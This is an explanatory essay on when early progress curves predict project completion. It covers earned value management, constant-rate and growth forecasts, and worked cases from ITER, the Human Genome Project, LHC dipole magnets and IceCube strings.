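# When early research progress forecasts completion and when it fails

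## What a progress curve is and how it becomes a forecast

A progress curve plots work done or performance reached against time. Engineers, funders and auditors use such curves to follow large projects such as particle accelerators, space telescopes and genome sequencing, and extend them to estimate when the work will end. An estimate from the early part of a curve is sometimes accurate to within months and sometimes wrong by a decade. Its accuracy depends largely on what the curve measures and whether the rate of work stays steady.

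### A small example

*What EVM Is*, a page of the US Government Accountability Office's guide to cost estimating, gives a railway example. A contractor agrees to lay 4 miles of track in 4 weeks for $4 million. After 3 weeks the contractor has spent only $2 million, but has laid just 1 mile. At the same pace and cost per mile, the whole job will take 12 weeks and cost $8 million.

The project's baseline is its approved plan of scope, cost and dates (4 miles, $4 million, 4 weeks). Earned value is the budgeted value of the work completed, which is $1 million here because the plan allotted $1 million to each mile. The "EVM" in the title stands for earned value management, the practice of comparing earned value with the plan and with the money spent. Suppose the owner accepts the delay and approves a new 12-week plan. Replacing the baseline like this is called rebaselining. Under the new plan,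 a crew that needs 3 weeks per mile is on schedule.

The first mile of a railway may go slowly because the contractor is still hiring and waiting for machines. This early period, in which a project builds capacity and its rate of output rises, is called the ramp-up. After 4 miles of track are laid, someone still has to join the sections, connect the signals and run a train over them. This work of joining finished parts into one system and making them work together is called integration. NASA gives integration its own phase. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), a yearly review of the space agency's large projects, NASA sets a project's baseline at the end of preliminary design, well before assembly, integration and testing start. The committed launch date therefore includes a guess about how integration will go.

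### From curve to date

Call the total work W, the work done so far w, and the present rate of work r. A constant-rate forecast divides what remains by the present rate:

T = (W − w) / r

For the railway that is 3 miles divided by a third of a mile per week, or 9 more weeks.

A growth forecast lets the rate itself keep growing. If the rate doubles every d years (d is the doubling time), then t years from now it will be r · 2^(t/d). Adding up the output from now until time T gives (r · d / ln 2) · (2^(T/d) − 1). Setting this equal to the remaining work and solving for T gives:

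T = d · log₂(1 + (W − w) · ln 2 / (r · d))

Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, derived the same expression to find how long a finite stock of fuel lasts when consumption grows by a fixed percentage a year. Tons of fuel in the ground take the place of units of work. When d is very long, the formula gives the constant-rate answer. It also works for a shrinking rate (a negative d) if the remaining work is small enough. If the remaining work is too large, the logarithm is undefined, which means the project never finishes.

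In an invented example, a laboratory must catalogue 10,000 samples. Its rate was 100 samples a year at the end of the first year, 200 at the end of the second and 400 at the end of the third. It has now catalogued about 500 samples, or 5%.

| What the rate does after year three | Years still to go |
|---|---|
| Stays at 400 a year | 23.8 |
| Keeps doubling every year | 4.1 |
| Doubles every two years from now on | 6.4 |
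| Doubles yearly for two more years, then stays level | 6.9 |
| Halves every five years | Never: output stops near 3,400 samples |

Every row starts from the same three years of data, so choosing between them requires knowing why the rate rose. The doubling may go on for a while if the laboratory has been installing machines and has room for many more, but the ramp-up is over if the room is full.

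The two formulas are also sensitive to different errors. If the total turns out to be 20,000 samples, the constant-rate forecast rises from about 24 years to about 49, while the yearly-doubling forecast rises by only one year. Growth forecasts are much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the total. With growth, percent complete is also a poor guide to time elapsed. Under yearly doubling, roughly half of all the samples fall in the final year, and the laboratory has already used 42% of its time when it is 5% complete.

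Few real projects follow either formula from start to finish. GAO's *EVM Process* describes the typical baseline as an S-curve, with a gradual build-up of effort, a stable middle and a gradual reduction near the end. A forecast that assumes the rate during the build-up will stay constant tends to give too late a date. For example, a straight line through the Human Genome Project's early output would have put the finish far later than it was. A forecast gives too early a date if it assumes growth will continue after the build-up ends, or if it extends the rate from the middle of the project and ignores the slowdown near the end.

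### Three kinds of curve

The formulas fit best where the curve counts similar units with a known total, such as miles of track, metres of cable or bases of DNA. An outsider can recount the units, and the next one should take about as much work as the last. Most of what can go wrong is in work that isn't counted, such as installing the signals when the count covers only finished track.

Reported percent complete is a less objective measure. It weights each task by its budget, so that a project can add feet of cabling to hours of design. The result depends on the rules for giving credit. Under a "50/50" rule, which managers use for short tasks, a task earns half its value when it starts. Activities such as programme management earn value as time passes, and GAO advises a closer look when these exceed 15% of the budget. The result also depends on how the budget is set. In a front-loaded baseline,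 early tasks carry a disproportionate share of the budget, so early progress looks better than it is and the money for later work runs short. In a "rubber" baseline, managers keep shifting the budget to match what they have spent, so the overrun never appears. The people under review therefore have some influence over both w and W.

A third sort of curve has no W at all. It follows a performance measure toward a threshold: the energy output of a fusion experiment, the score of an AI system on a test, the price of a solar panel. If the level now is L, the threshold is L* and the level doubles every d years, the growth forecast is

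T = d · log₂(L* / L)

with the fraction turned over, and a halving time for d, when the measure is falling. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts of this type on the costs of 53 technologies. Solar modules cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, with an average fall of about 10% a year since 1980. At that pace the price halves in between six and seven years, so someone who was waiting in 2013 for 41 cents a watt would have named a date around 2020. The same paper has two warnings beside the solar curve. The price of coal has moved up and down for 150 years without any long-term trend, and the cost of nuclear electricity has generally risen. A steady exponential has to be found in the data for each technology before anyone extends it.

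Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year brings the usual improvement plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate, so forecast errors grow the further ahead one forecasts, even if the trend is known exactly. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms treats each shock as temporary and so understates the uncertainty of distant forecasts. Some technologies' trends did break, but in this data the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

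A smooth performance curve up to today is weak evidence that somebody will reach the threshold, because nobody may yet know how to do it. A contractor laying track, by contrast, already knows how to lay the fourth mile. Later sections test each kind of curve against projects whose outcomes are known.

### Scoring an old forecast

It is easy to pick a curve that would have worked once the outcome is known, so a good fit to the whole record doesn't show that a curve could have forecast the outcome. Farmer and Lafond avoid this problem by hindcasting, in which, they write, we "put ourselves in the past, pretend we don't know the future" and forecast from there. For a project, this means estimating r and d only from data that existed on the forecast date, using W as people stated it then, and choosing between constant rate and growth before looking at the outcome.

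Published work often falls short of this standard. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, examined 327 articles in full and kept the 25 that described their technique clearly, presented their data and measures, and checked their forecasts against data held back from the fitting. Not all of the other 302 failed the last requirement, but 25 articles is little evidence for a field that relies on extrapolation.

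A forecast is fairly judged by comparing predicted with actual remaining time. Comparing total durations makes late forecasts look more accurate than they are, because most of the total has already passed. The table shows the calculation for three NASA projects that rebaselined and have since flown: an experimental aircraft with a quieter sonic boom (the Low Boom Flight Demonstrator), a US-Indian radar satellite (NISAR) and the Orion crew capsule. The dates come from GAO, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

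| Project | Original date | Revised date (approved) | Actual date | Months late, original | Months late, revised | Actual ÷ predicted time left at revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Boom Flight Demonstrator | Jan 2022 | Oct 2024 (Jan 2024) | Oct 2025 | 45 | 12 | 2.3 |
| NISAR | Sep 2022 | Oct 2024 (Aug 2022) | Jul 2025 | 34 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Orion | Apr 2023 | May 2024 (Aug 2021) | Apr 2026 | 36 | 23 | 1.7 |

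Orion missed its revised date by the most months, but the aircraft's revised date was a much worse forecast relative to the time left. NASA expected the aircraft to take nine more months, and it took twenty-one. These projects were already in enough trouble to need a new baseline, so their ratios can't be generalized to other projects. In the same portfolio, a probe called IMAP launched three months ahead of its original date. The dates are also official commitments that include some reserve time, not simple extensions of a curve, but they can be scored the same way.

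The table lists original and revised dates separately because the original date tests what people knew at the start, while a revised date tests a later and easier forecast. Mixing them can make almost any project look punctual. Revision is common. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, has had several baselines. GAO's *Information Technology* (2008) surveyed a random sample of 180 of the US government's 778 major computing projects and estimated that agencies had rebaselined 48% of the 778, about half of those at least twice. Many of the revisions had legitimate causes. Managers most often cited changes in requirements, objectives or scope (55%) and changes in funding (44%). But in defence programmes a new baseline also reset measured cost growth to zero, and Congress later required the Pentagon to report against the original baseline as well as the current one.

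Some projects have both a promised completion date and an earlier internal target. NASA committed to launching its Space Launch System rocket by November 2018, but the contractors' earned value figures tracked progress toward an internal goal of December 2017. GAO pointed out that those figures did not readily show whether the programme was on track for November 2018. The rocket first flew in 2022.

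Ten annual forecasts from one project are not ten independent tests, because one bad assumption can make them all wrong. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) handles the same problem in repeated cost forecasts for a single technology by simulating many artificial datasets with the same structure as the real data to estimate how much error chance alone would produce. With only a handful of large science projects, it is more honest to count each project, rather than each forecast, as one test.

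### Gaps in the evidence

Few projects publish a full series of planned and actual progress. Usually only a start date, a promised date and a finish date survive, sometimes with yearly snapshots between them. GAO's *Baseline and Current Schedules* urges managers to archive the "as-built" schedule, the record of what happened and when, because later estimates can draw on it. Researchers have had to assemble such records themselves. For *Construction and evaluation framework for a real-life project database*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2015) built a collection larger and more diverse than earlier ones, yet in its early years it held only about fifty projects, most of them in construction. Song, Song and Browning (2026), whose own model draws on 97 real projects, wrote that most models for monitoring projects lack empirical validation.

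The set of projects on record also changes. GAO counts 14 years of delay across the 18 NASA projects in development. Orion, NISAR and the low-boom aircraft account for about nine and a half of those, and all three leave the portfolio next year because they have flown. The total will drop sharply even if no remaining project speeds up. Cancelled projects also drop out, since they have no finish date to score.

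Finally, a forecast can change the effort that follows it. GAO's *A Process for Creating and Maintaining Reliable Schedules* tells managers to create recovery options when they forecast a significant delay. If extra crews then help the project finish on time, the forecast will look wrong in the record, even though the project had been heading for a delay. Managers may also cancel the work. Worsening cost and schedule performance was among NASA's reasons for abandoning the upper stage of SLS Block 1B, a more powerful version of its Moon rocket, so no one will learn whether the promised date of January 2028 was achievable. Anyone who scores an old forecast should therefore check whether money, staff or scope changed after it was made.

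## Deciding what counts as finished

If a forecast's end point is wrong, the arithmetic can be flawless and still give the date of some other event. A forecaster should be able to answer four questions before extending a curve:

- Who declares completion? Usually the people doing the work do, which is tolerable if an outsider can check them.
- What do they measure? Anyone can verify that a train has run from one end of the line to the other. A weighted percentage depends on who chose the weights, and when.
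- What does the definition leave out? A count of finished track leaves out the signals.
- Has the finish moved since the curve began? If so, some of the old progress may not count toward the new finish.

ITER had an endpoint that anyone could have verified. For years it published a rising completion percentage, but that percentage was a poor guide to when the project would reach the endpoint.

### How ITER counted

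ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to confine a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their atoms. Its main goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a ratio physicists write as Q = 10. In 2016 its governing council agreed a baseline that set "first plasma", the machine's first production of any plasma, for 2025. This finish date had already moved from earlier targets of 2016, 2019 and 2020, according to the timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

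The seven partners (the European Union, China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States) make about 90% of their contributions in kind, as components and buildings, and ITER doesn't know what they pay their contractors. In ITER's *How do we know where we stand?*, Colette Ricketts of its project control office describes the solution. ITER divided construction into some 18,000 tasks and gave each a value in an internal currency, the ITER Unit of Account. The partners reported their progress every month, and ITER added up the value of the completed work. This is earned value without the actual costs. In late November 2017 the sum looked like this (the last column multiplies the two before it):

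| Type of work | Share of total | Complete | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 24% | 93.9% | 22.5 |
| Manufacturing and building construction | 48% | 54.2% | 26.0 |
| Delivery | 8% | about 23% | 1.8 |
| Assembly and installation | 20% | about 1% | 0.2 |

The points add up to about 50.5, and ITER published 50.9%, presumably because it used unrounded figures. ITER had completed half of the work by value, nearly all of it in design, manufacturing and buildings, and had done almost none of the assembly.

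The shares add up to 100% with no separate entry for commissioning, the testing of systems before operation. ITER (2017) also did not mention commissioning in its definition of "total construction work scope" when it announced the halfway mark. A year later the director-general, Bernard Bigot, included it when describing the metrics, so it may have been counted under assembly. If it wasn't, the curve could have reached 100% with months of testing left before any plasma.

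### The date the percentage implied

In *Status of ITER Project Progress*, Bigot (2018) used the percentage to make a constant-rate forecast. He told a Japanese fusion forum that ITER would be nearly 60% complete by the end of the year, that it was gaining 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points a month, and that 85 months remained until December 2025. "This demonstrates that we are on track," he concluded. By his figures, ITER was well ahead of schedule, because the remaining 40 points would take about 62 months at 0.65 a month, and the project would reach 100% in early 2024.

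The same calculation can be repeated with later annual figures. ITER's *Corporate Highlights* for 2019 put the percentage at 67.3% at the end of that year, *Corporate highlights 2020* put it at 72.1% a year later, and *Corporate Highlights 2021* put it at 75.8%. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures, using Bigot's own rate in the first row and the past year's gain in the others.

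| End of | Complete | Points per month | Months left at that rate | Implied first plasma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | nearly 60% | 0.65 | 62 | early 2024 |
| 2019 | 67.3% | 0.61 | 54 | mid-2024 |
| 2020 | 72.1% | 0.40 | 70 | late 2026 |
| 2021 | 75.8% | 0.31 | 78 | mid-2028 |

ITER's completion level rose about 16 points over three years, while the time left grew from 62 months to 78. The level alone suggested steady progress, but the yearly gain was a sign of trouble by the end of 2020. The pandemic had closed factories by then, so an analyst could reasonably have expected the yearly gain to recover.

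ITER's statements lagged behind these figures. In its report on 2020, ITER still treated 2025 as possible if corrective measures worked. During 2021 it acknowledged that late components were affecting the schedule, but it kept measuring progress against the 2016 baseline. In 2024 it said that it had been publicly clear since October 2020 that 2025 was unachievable.

### Why the percentage rose while the date receded

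Under its 2016 baseline, ITER credited progress using the values that plan assigned to each task. When a task turns out to need twice the time, its share of the total doesn't grow, and work the planners overlooked has no share. In 2021 ITER was preparing a new baseline, partly to add what it called "missing items".

The order of the work mattered too. Thousands of people around the world could design and manufacture parts in parallel, but the core of the machine has to be assembled in one pit. ITER's 2021 financial report put manufacturing for first plasma at 87% complete. If the buildings were equally complete and the 2017 weights still applied, manufacturing and construction accounted for only about 6 of the 24 remaining percentage points. Most of the rest must have been in delivery and assembly, where ITER had the least experience.

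The core consists of nine modules, each containing a 40-degree slice of the vacuum vessel (the steel chamber that holds the plasma), a thermal shield and two magnet coils. ITER lowered the first module into the pit in May 2022 and halted assembly that November. Factory welding had distorted the edges where the slices were to join, and chlorine residues had caused cracks in the shield's cooling pipes. ITER's *Annual Report 2022* lists the "reverse works" that followed, including lifting the installed module out and taking it apart. ITER had already counted parts as manufactured, delivered and even installed that now needed repair. It no longer had a credible baseline, so it tracked its performance against a one-year work plan.

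Bigot died in May 2022, and Pietro Barabaschi succeeded him. In October 2023, World Nuclear News' *ITER director general promises 'realistic' project timeline* quoted Barabaschi as saying there was no way ITER would have first plasma in 2025, and "I think there was no way even three years ago." A later World Nuclear News article, *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June*, paraphrased him as saying that ITER would have missed the date even without the pandemic and the repairs.

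The quoted words are a little weaker than the paraphrase, because the pandemic had already begun in October 2020, but Barabaschi's other remarks support the stronger reading. He called the time allowed for assembly and commissioning unrealistic and said "it's always aggressive the way we plan, but it should not be surreal". A new director has some incentive to blame the old plan, but the assembly record supports his criticism. One module took 18 months to assemble and install in 2021. At that pace, nine modules would take almost seven years with two assembly tools in parallel. However, ITER expected to speed up, and it prepared the second vessel slice for the tooling in half the time of the first.

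ITER (2024), the summary of a press conference on the new baseline, lists a similar mix of causes: the pandemic, first-of-a-kind components that proved harder than expected, quality problems that led to repairs, and some manufacturing and assembly plans that were too optimistic. ITER has not divided the delay among these causes.

### A finish with little in it

Even an accurate forecast of first plasma would have been of limited use. The 2016 plan called for a brief test in hydrogen at 100,000 amperes, 1/150 of the full plasma current. The machine would have lacked its divertor, which absorbs intense heat, and the blocks that shield the vessel. ITER now says the test would have had "relatively minimal scientific value". Engineers would then have resumed assembly, in four stages, and reached full current only in 2033, eight years after the progress curve hit 100%.

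The 2024 baseline drops the test. ITER will install the divertor, shield blocks and more heating before it begins 27 months of research. Some of that research will use deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The power-producing experiments need a mixture of deuterium and tritium, a heavier, radioactive form.

| Stage | 2016 baseline | 2024 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma as a brief test | 2025 | Dropped |
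| Start of research operation | No equivalent | 2034 |
| Deuterium-deuterium fusion | About 2035 | 2035 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Start of deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 |

Physics World called this a decade-long delay, which is about right if you compare the 2034 start of research with the first plasma planned for 2025. Barabaschi disagreed in ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*, where he likened the old first plasma to a machine test on a "relatively 'naked' machine" and argued that starting with a more complete machine would recover some of the lost time. ITER instead counts delays of three years to full magnetic energy and four years to deuterium-tritium operation, and €5 billion in extra costs.

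ITER is right to compare the same milestone in its old and new schedules, since a brief hydrogen test is not the machine's purpose. But its comparison has no old date for Q = 10, the result that would justify the machine. In *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, a 2025 conference paper, Barabaschi gives the new target as 2044. Bigot spoke in 2018 of deuterium-tritium operation "with full fusion power in 2035". Taken literally, that means the main goal has slipped nine years. He may have meant only that deuterium-tritium operation would begin in 2035, in which case ITER's figure of four years is the fair one.

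### Progress since 2024

ITER has kept to the new plan so far. Barabaschi reports a schedule performance index of 1.0 for 2024 and 2025, which means that ITER completed as much work as planned, and a cost performance index of 1.1, which means that the completed work had been budgeted at 10% more than it cost. Assembling and installing a module now takes about seven months. Two repaired modules went into the pit in April and June 2025. ITER (2026) announced in July that it had installed the sixth module, almost six months ahead of schedule. According to *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Guancha, ITER installed the seventh on 25 and 26 November and expects to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027.

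This is better evidence than the old percentage. Outsiders can count the modules in the pit, and installing them is part of the assembly work that had barely started in 2017. The index of 1.0 is less informative because it measures ITER against a plan its managers wrote after the delays, so it doesn't show how far the project has fallen behind its original schedule.

Once all nine modules are in place, ITER plans to weld the vessel slices together simultaneously, and it needs the French nuclear regulator's permission to start. Crews then have to install 440 shield blocks, 54 divertor cassettes and 18 kilometres of cable inside the vessel. ITER aims to complete integrated commissioning in 18 months, six of them held in reserve. The project has gained six months so far because crews learned to do a repeated lift faster, but they have never done most of the remaining jobs on this machine.

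### The genome's two completion dates

In 2003, the Human Genome Project's international consortium declared the project complete, more than two years ahead of schedule, by a public standard. According to *2003*, a history page from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a finished sequence has no more than one error in 10,000 bases (the chemical letters of DNA) and is nearly continuous, with only a few short gaps. The sequence the consortium announced covered 99% of the euchromatic portion of the genome, the loosely packed DNA that contains most genes.

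The consortium judged its own work, as ITER did. But another laboratory can test the consortium's claim about error rates, coverage and gaps by sequencing the same stretch again, whereas nobody outside ITER could have recomputed the 75.8% figure.

The standard also left out part of the genome, and the 2003 sequence covered about 92% of the whole. Much of the remaining DNA is tightly packed and highly repetitive, and the institute described some areas as "difficult, if not impossible" to sequence with the technology of the time. In 2022, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published a gapless sequence of every chromosome except Y.

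Both dates are correct, but for different definitions of finished. By 2003 biologists had an accurate reference for nearly all the DNA that contains genes, which was the project's primary goal. A sequence without gaps took until 2022, or 2023 for the Y chromosome. The project's methods could not read the last 8% of the genome, so its past rate of sequencing could not be used to predict when that part would be finished. A forecaster who extended the trend from 92% to 100% in 2003 would have expected too short a wait, because the project had been producing sequence quickly.

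## Counting repeated units: when the production rate gave the date

More than four years ahead, a forecaster could predict to within about a year when the Human Genome Project would finish the 92% of the genome it could read. This required counting the finished bases and judging how fast the sequencing rate would rise. The count alone was misleading, because at the rate of the day the work would have lasted until about 2030. The builders of the Large Hadron Collider's magnets and of the IceCube neutrino telescope also had a known number of similar units to make, and their first counts were just as misleading.

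### The genome in October 1998

By October 1998, sequencing centres around the world had finished 180 million bases of human DNA, about 6% of the genome's roughly 3 billion, and could finish another 90 million a year. That month the project's American leaders published a plan to complete the sequence by the end of 2003, two years earlier than they had projected. The table applies the constant-rate and growth formulas to these figures.

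| Rate after October 1998 | Years to finish | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 90 million bases a year | 31.3 | Early 2030 |
| Jumps at once to 500 million a year, the plan's capacity goal | 5.6 | Mid-2004 |
| Doubles every two years | 7.1 | End of 2005 |
| Doubles every 1.4 years | 5.6 | Mid-2004 |
| Doubles every 1.2 years | 5.1 | End of 2003 |
| Doubles every year | 4.5 | April 2003 |

The consortium declared the sequence complete in April 2003, the month that yearly doubling predicts. The match is partly luck, because yearly doubling is only an illustrative assumption. The 1998 figures give no particular reason to choose it, and a doubling time five months longer delays the predicted finish by more than a year.

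The two slightly longer doubling times are better supported. The plan charts finished human sequence in GenBank, the public DNA database, from January 1995 onward. If output had always grown by a fixed proportion each year, a total of 180 million bases and a rate of 90 million a year would imply a doubling time of about 1.4 years (the total divided by the rate, times ln 2). Real growth was surely less regular, and capacity is not quite the same as output. But the rate had clearly risen, because even if GenBank had held no human sequence in January 1995, the centres would have averaged less than 50 million bases a year since then.

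The 1.2-year doubling time comes from the plan's milestones, which were 1 billion bases finished by the end of 2001 and the rest by the end of 2003. Starting from 90 million bases a year, production would meet both dates if it doubled about every 1.2 years. A forecaster would therefore have predicted mid-2004 from the record or the end of 2003 from the plan. Both dates are somewhat late, but far closer to the actual completion date than 2030.

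The capacity goal was a worse guide than the milestones. The leaders asked for at least 500 million finished bases a year by the end of 2003. Even if the centres had reached that rate immediately, they would have needed until mid-2004 to finish. The milestones left 2 billion bases for the last two years, or 1 billion a year. Elsewhere the plan called for expanding capacity only two- to threefold. A forecaster could have found these inconsistencies by simple division, and they were a reason to treat 500 million as a minimum.

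As usual with growth forecasts, the exact size of the job mattered much less. With yearly doubling, leaving out the DNA that the finishing standard excluded moves the forecast completion date only six weeks earlier.

### Why growth was a reasonable bet

In 1998 there were reasons besides the rising curve to expect more growth. The project's 1993 target was to sequence 80 million bases from all organisms by 1998, and the centres finished 291 million. Engineers had validated a new type of machine that separates DNA fragments in thin capillaries instead of slabs of gel. The US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, were committed to paying for the work.

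In May 1998 a new company, Celera Genomics, also set out to sequence the genome, and the public project's scientists feared that people might have to pay to see the result. In *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, Russo reported that Robert Waterston, who directed a large sequencing centre in St. Louis, later attributed the acceleration to the new machines and Celera's announcement.

Cost was the main constraint. A finished base cost about 50 cents in 1998, so the remaining 2.8 billion would have cost $1.4 billion. The original proposal for the project had called for about $200 million a year for everything, including mapping and other organisms. The price had to fall, and the plan aimed for 25 cents or less per base. *The Human Genome Project*, an account by three of the project's managers, Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, reports that by November 2002 the centres could finish 1,400 million bases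 a year at about 9 cents each. That comes to $126 million a year, almost the same as the $125 million for 500 million bases at 25 cents, so the lower price paid for the extra output.

The managers also had evidence that output might not grow quickly. In February 1999, with less than 15% of the genome sequenced, Francis Collins proposed to the centres' directors that they bring forward a "working draft" by 18 months, to the spring of 2000. The centres would have to increase output roughly tenfold within a few months. Until then, Collins and colleagues write, attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. The new machines also performed poorly for their first few months in large-scale use. The centres nevertheless released the draft in June 2000.

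An outsider in February 1999 would have been right to doubt the new date, because one success after many failures doesn't make a tenfold increase a sensible default. But the same experience was compatible with yearly doubling, which was at the bottom of the range that centres had found difficult to exceed. The production rate rose from 90 million bases a year in October 1998 to 1,400 million in November 2002. That is almost four doublings in about four years, so the illustrative growth rate was close to the real average.

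People could still misjudge the finish date by counting the wrong thing. The centres worked in two phases. Machines read random, overlapping fragments, which software assembled into a draft with gaps, and then staff closed the gaps and resolved discrepancies. By January 2000 the 20 centres were together reading 1,000 bases a second, or more than 31 billion a year. That was ten times the length of the genome, but the method required several reads of each stretch, and the finishing phase took more labour than the reading. The target for the draft was to cover at least 90% of the genome. Anyone who took this to mean that the project was 90% complete in June 2000 would have expected it to end within months, but it took almost three more years.

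Even the percentages from 1998 and 1999 are hard to compare. The plan's figure for October 1998 was 6%. Waterston gave 10% for about the same time, and Collins gave "less than 15%" for a date only four months later. At 90 million bases a year, four months of work adds just 1% of the genome. The higher figures probably include draft sequence. Someone who plotted 6% and 15% on one curve would have greatly overestimated the growth.

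### The collider's 1,232 dipoles

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva, to collide protons. The collider needs 1,232 superconducting dipole magnets, each about 15 metres long, to bend its beams. CERN split production of their "cold masses" (the magnets without the insulating vessels around them) equally among a French consortium, Ansaldo in Italy and Babcock Noell in Germany. Each supplier made 30 cold masses in a trial series before starting its main order.

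CERN reported progress on a public web page, the LHC Dashboard. *LHC Superconducting Dipole Production Follow-up* (Modena, Bajko and colleagues, 2006) reproduces its chart, which has a curve for contractual deliveries, one for actual deliveries and a "just in time" curve for the latest deliveries that would keep installation on schedule. The distance between the contractual and just-in-time curves was the slack. A fourth curve counted accepted collared coils, the steel-clamped windings at the center of each magnet. Because the suppliers made the coils first, this curve was an early indicator of magnet deliveries.

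Production began slowly, at about eight cold masses a month in March and April 2003, according to Rossi's May 2003 conference paper, *The LHC Superconducting Magnets*. The suppliers had nearly finished the 90 trial magnets. Even counting all 90 as finished, a forecast at that constant rate would have put the last dipole in 2015. CERN was then about 60 magnets behind the contract. Rossi described this as a delay of roughly two months, which was true only at the planned rate of 30 to 35 a month. At eight a month, 60 magnets would take seven and a half months.

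Rossi expected a fourfold increase by the second half of 2004, and gave evidence for it. The suppliers had achieved the required rate at each stage except welding, though not simultaneously. Their output of poles, the wound halves of each coil assembly, was already enough for 15 dipoles a month. In welding, they still had to cut repairs to almost none. Rossi (2004), in *LHC dipole production begins to take off*, later reported that repairs fell by an order of magnitude after that May.

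By early December 2003 CERN had 154 dipoles and was receiving more than one every working day, or about 22 a month. The next table compares three forecasts from that date.

| Rate after early December 2003 | Months to finish | Last dipole |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at about 22 a month | 49 | January 2008 |
| Keeps doubling every five and a half months, as it had since spring | 16 | March 2005 |
| Levels off at the planned 30–35 a month | 31–36 | July–November 2006 |
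| Actual | 35 | November 2006 |

Both simple formulas failed badly. The growth forecast put the end of production in March 2005, but CERN's *LHC Milestones* recorded the delivery of the 616th dipole that month, exactly half the total. The planned rate gave a good answer, even though the calculation ignores the few months the suppliers still needed to reach that rate.

By mid-2004 the ramp-up was over. Rossi's production review that summer, *Experience with LHC Magnets from Prototyping to Large-Scale Industrial Production and Integration*, reported 30 to 35 dipoles a month and deliveries that matched a forecast from May 2003. Rossi expected the last dipole by September 2006, and still gave that date the following January in *What are today's issues in the production of the Main Bends* (2005). *Description of the Main Features of the Series Production of the LHC* (Savary, Bajko and colleagues,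 2008) reports that the 1,232nd cold mass arrived in the first half of November 2006. The suppliers took a little over 28 months, compared with the 27 predicted in the review. This error of about 5% was far smaller than for the three rebaselined NASA projects.

A constant-rate forecast made at the halfway point in March 2005 also works. At 30 to 35 a month, the remaining 616 dipoles would have arrived between mid-September and mid-December 2006.

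The total rate hid large differences between suppliers. In mid-2004 one was ahead of schedule, another slightly behind and the third a long way behind. Rossi (2006), in *The longest journey*, explains that Babcock Noell had hired 30–40% more people than the others and delivered up to four magnets a week, when about three would have met its contract. It finished in November 2005, seven months early. CERN provided most of the components and would have run short of them if all three suppliers had worked at that pace.

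In *Status Report on the Superconducting Dipole Magnet Production for the LHC* (2007), Bajko, Bertinelli and colleagues reported that production was about 95% complete in August 2006 and expected the last dipole for the tunnel by the end of October. CERN had received 1,160 dipoles by mid-August. Deliveries had averaged about 33 a month since March 2005, but the last 72 arrived at about 25 a month, most likely because Babcock Noell, one of the three suppliers, had finished early. The delay was only a week or two, but when few units remain, a forecaster should check how many production lines are still running.

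### Why the early magnets were slow

Workers got faster with practice, and the improvement followed a pattern that manufacturers know well. Fessia, Regis and Rossi (2007), in *Industrial Learning Curves*, fitted the suppliers' records with the formula

t(n) = t(1) · n^(log₂ p)

where t(n) is the working time for the nth magnet and p is the fraction to which that time falls whenever the number of completed magnets doubles. They estimated p at between 0.80 and 0.85, similar to shipbuilding and repetitive electrical work.

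With these values, the 40th magnet takes 31–42% as long as the first, and the 416th, the last in each supplier's share, takes 14–24% as long. More than three-quarters of the time saved per magnet comes within the first 40. Fessia and colleagues likewise conclude that most of the learning was over after 30 to 40 units. Across three suppliers, that is 90 to 120 magnets, or less than 10% of the total. Assuming a constant production rate based on this period was bound to give a completion date that was much too late.

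The same formula explains why growth couldn't continue for long. Learning depends on the number of units made, so each further improvement takes twice as many magnets as the one before. The suppliers could also add staff, but new staff had to learn too, as Rossi's charts for one supplier show after each round of hiring.

CERN had used the idea in advance. In January 2004, Rossi compared the time one supplier needed for each coil with a learning curve from the 2001 tender, and found close agreement. The suppliers had completed only a few magnets at the time of the tender, and Rossi called the original figures more an educated guess than a proven reality. CERN demanded delivery by June 2006 to give itself some contingency, but the suppliers offered November 2006 and finished that month. They had some control over this result, since they could hire people when they fell behind.

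Not every delivered magnet was usable. CERN tested every dipole at its operating temperature of 1.9 degrees above absolute zero and sent 24 back to the factories, according to Savary and colleagues. CERN itself repaired an electrical connection on about 20% of the main series. In August 2006, when 94% of the dipoles had been delivered, CERN had accepted more than 1,000 and installed just over half. These counts were all accurate, but only deliveries were close to complete. The dipole forecast covered the magnets and not the collider, which ran late because of problems in assembly and testing.

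### IceCube's strings

IceCube detects neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter, in about a cubic kilometre of ice beneath the South Pole. Its sensors hang on cables called strings, each holding 60 sensors. To install a string, a crew melted a hole 2,500 metres deep with a hot-water drill, lowered the string and let the water freeze around it. Crews could do this only in the Antarctic summer, so there is one count of installed strings per season.

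The first five counts in the table below come from Yeck's *Construction Completion & Initial Operations Update* (2009). The sixth comes from *IceCube Enhanced Hot Water Drill functional description*, by Benson, Cherwinka and colleagues, and the seventh from *IceCube Construction Complete!*, a page on a South Pole history site. The seven counts add up to 86. The last column applies each season's rate to the remaining strings, using the planned total of 80 until 2008 and 86 from 2009.

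| Season | Strings installed | Running total | Last season at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 1 | 1 | 2083–84 |
| 2005–06 | 8 | 9 | 2014–15 |
| 2006–07 | 13 | 22 | 2011–12 |
| 2007–08 | 18 | 40 | 2010–11 |
| 2008–09 | 19 | 59 | 2010–11 |
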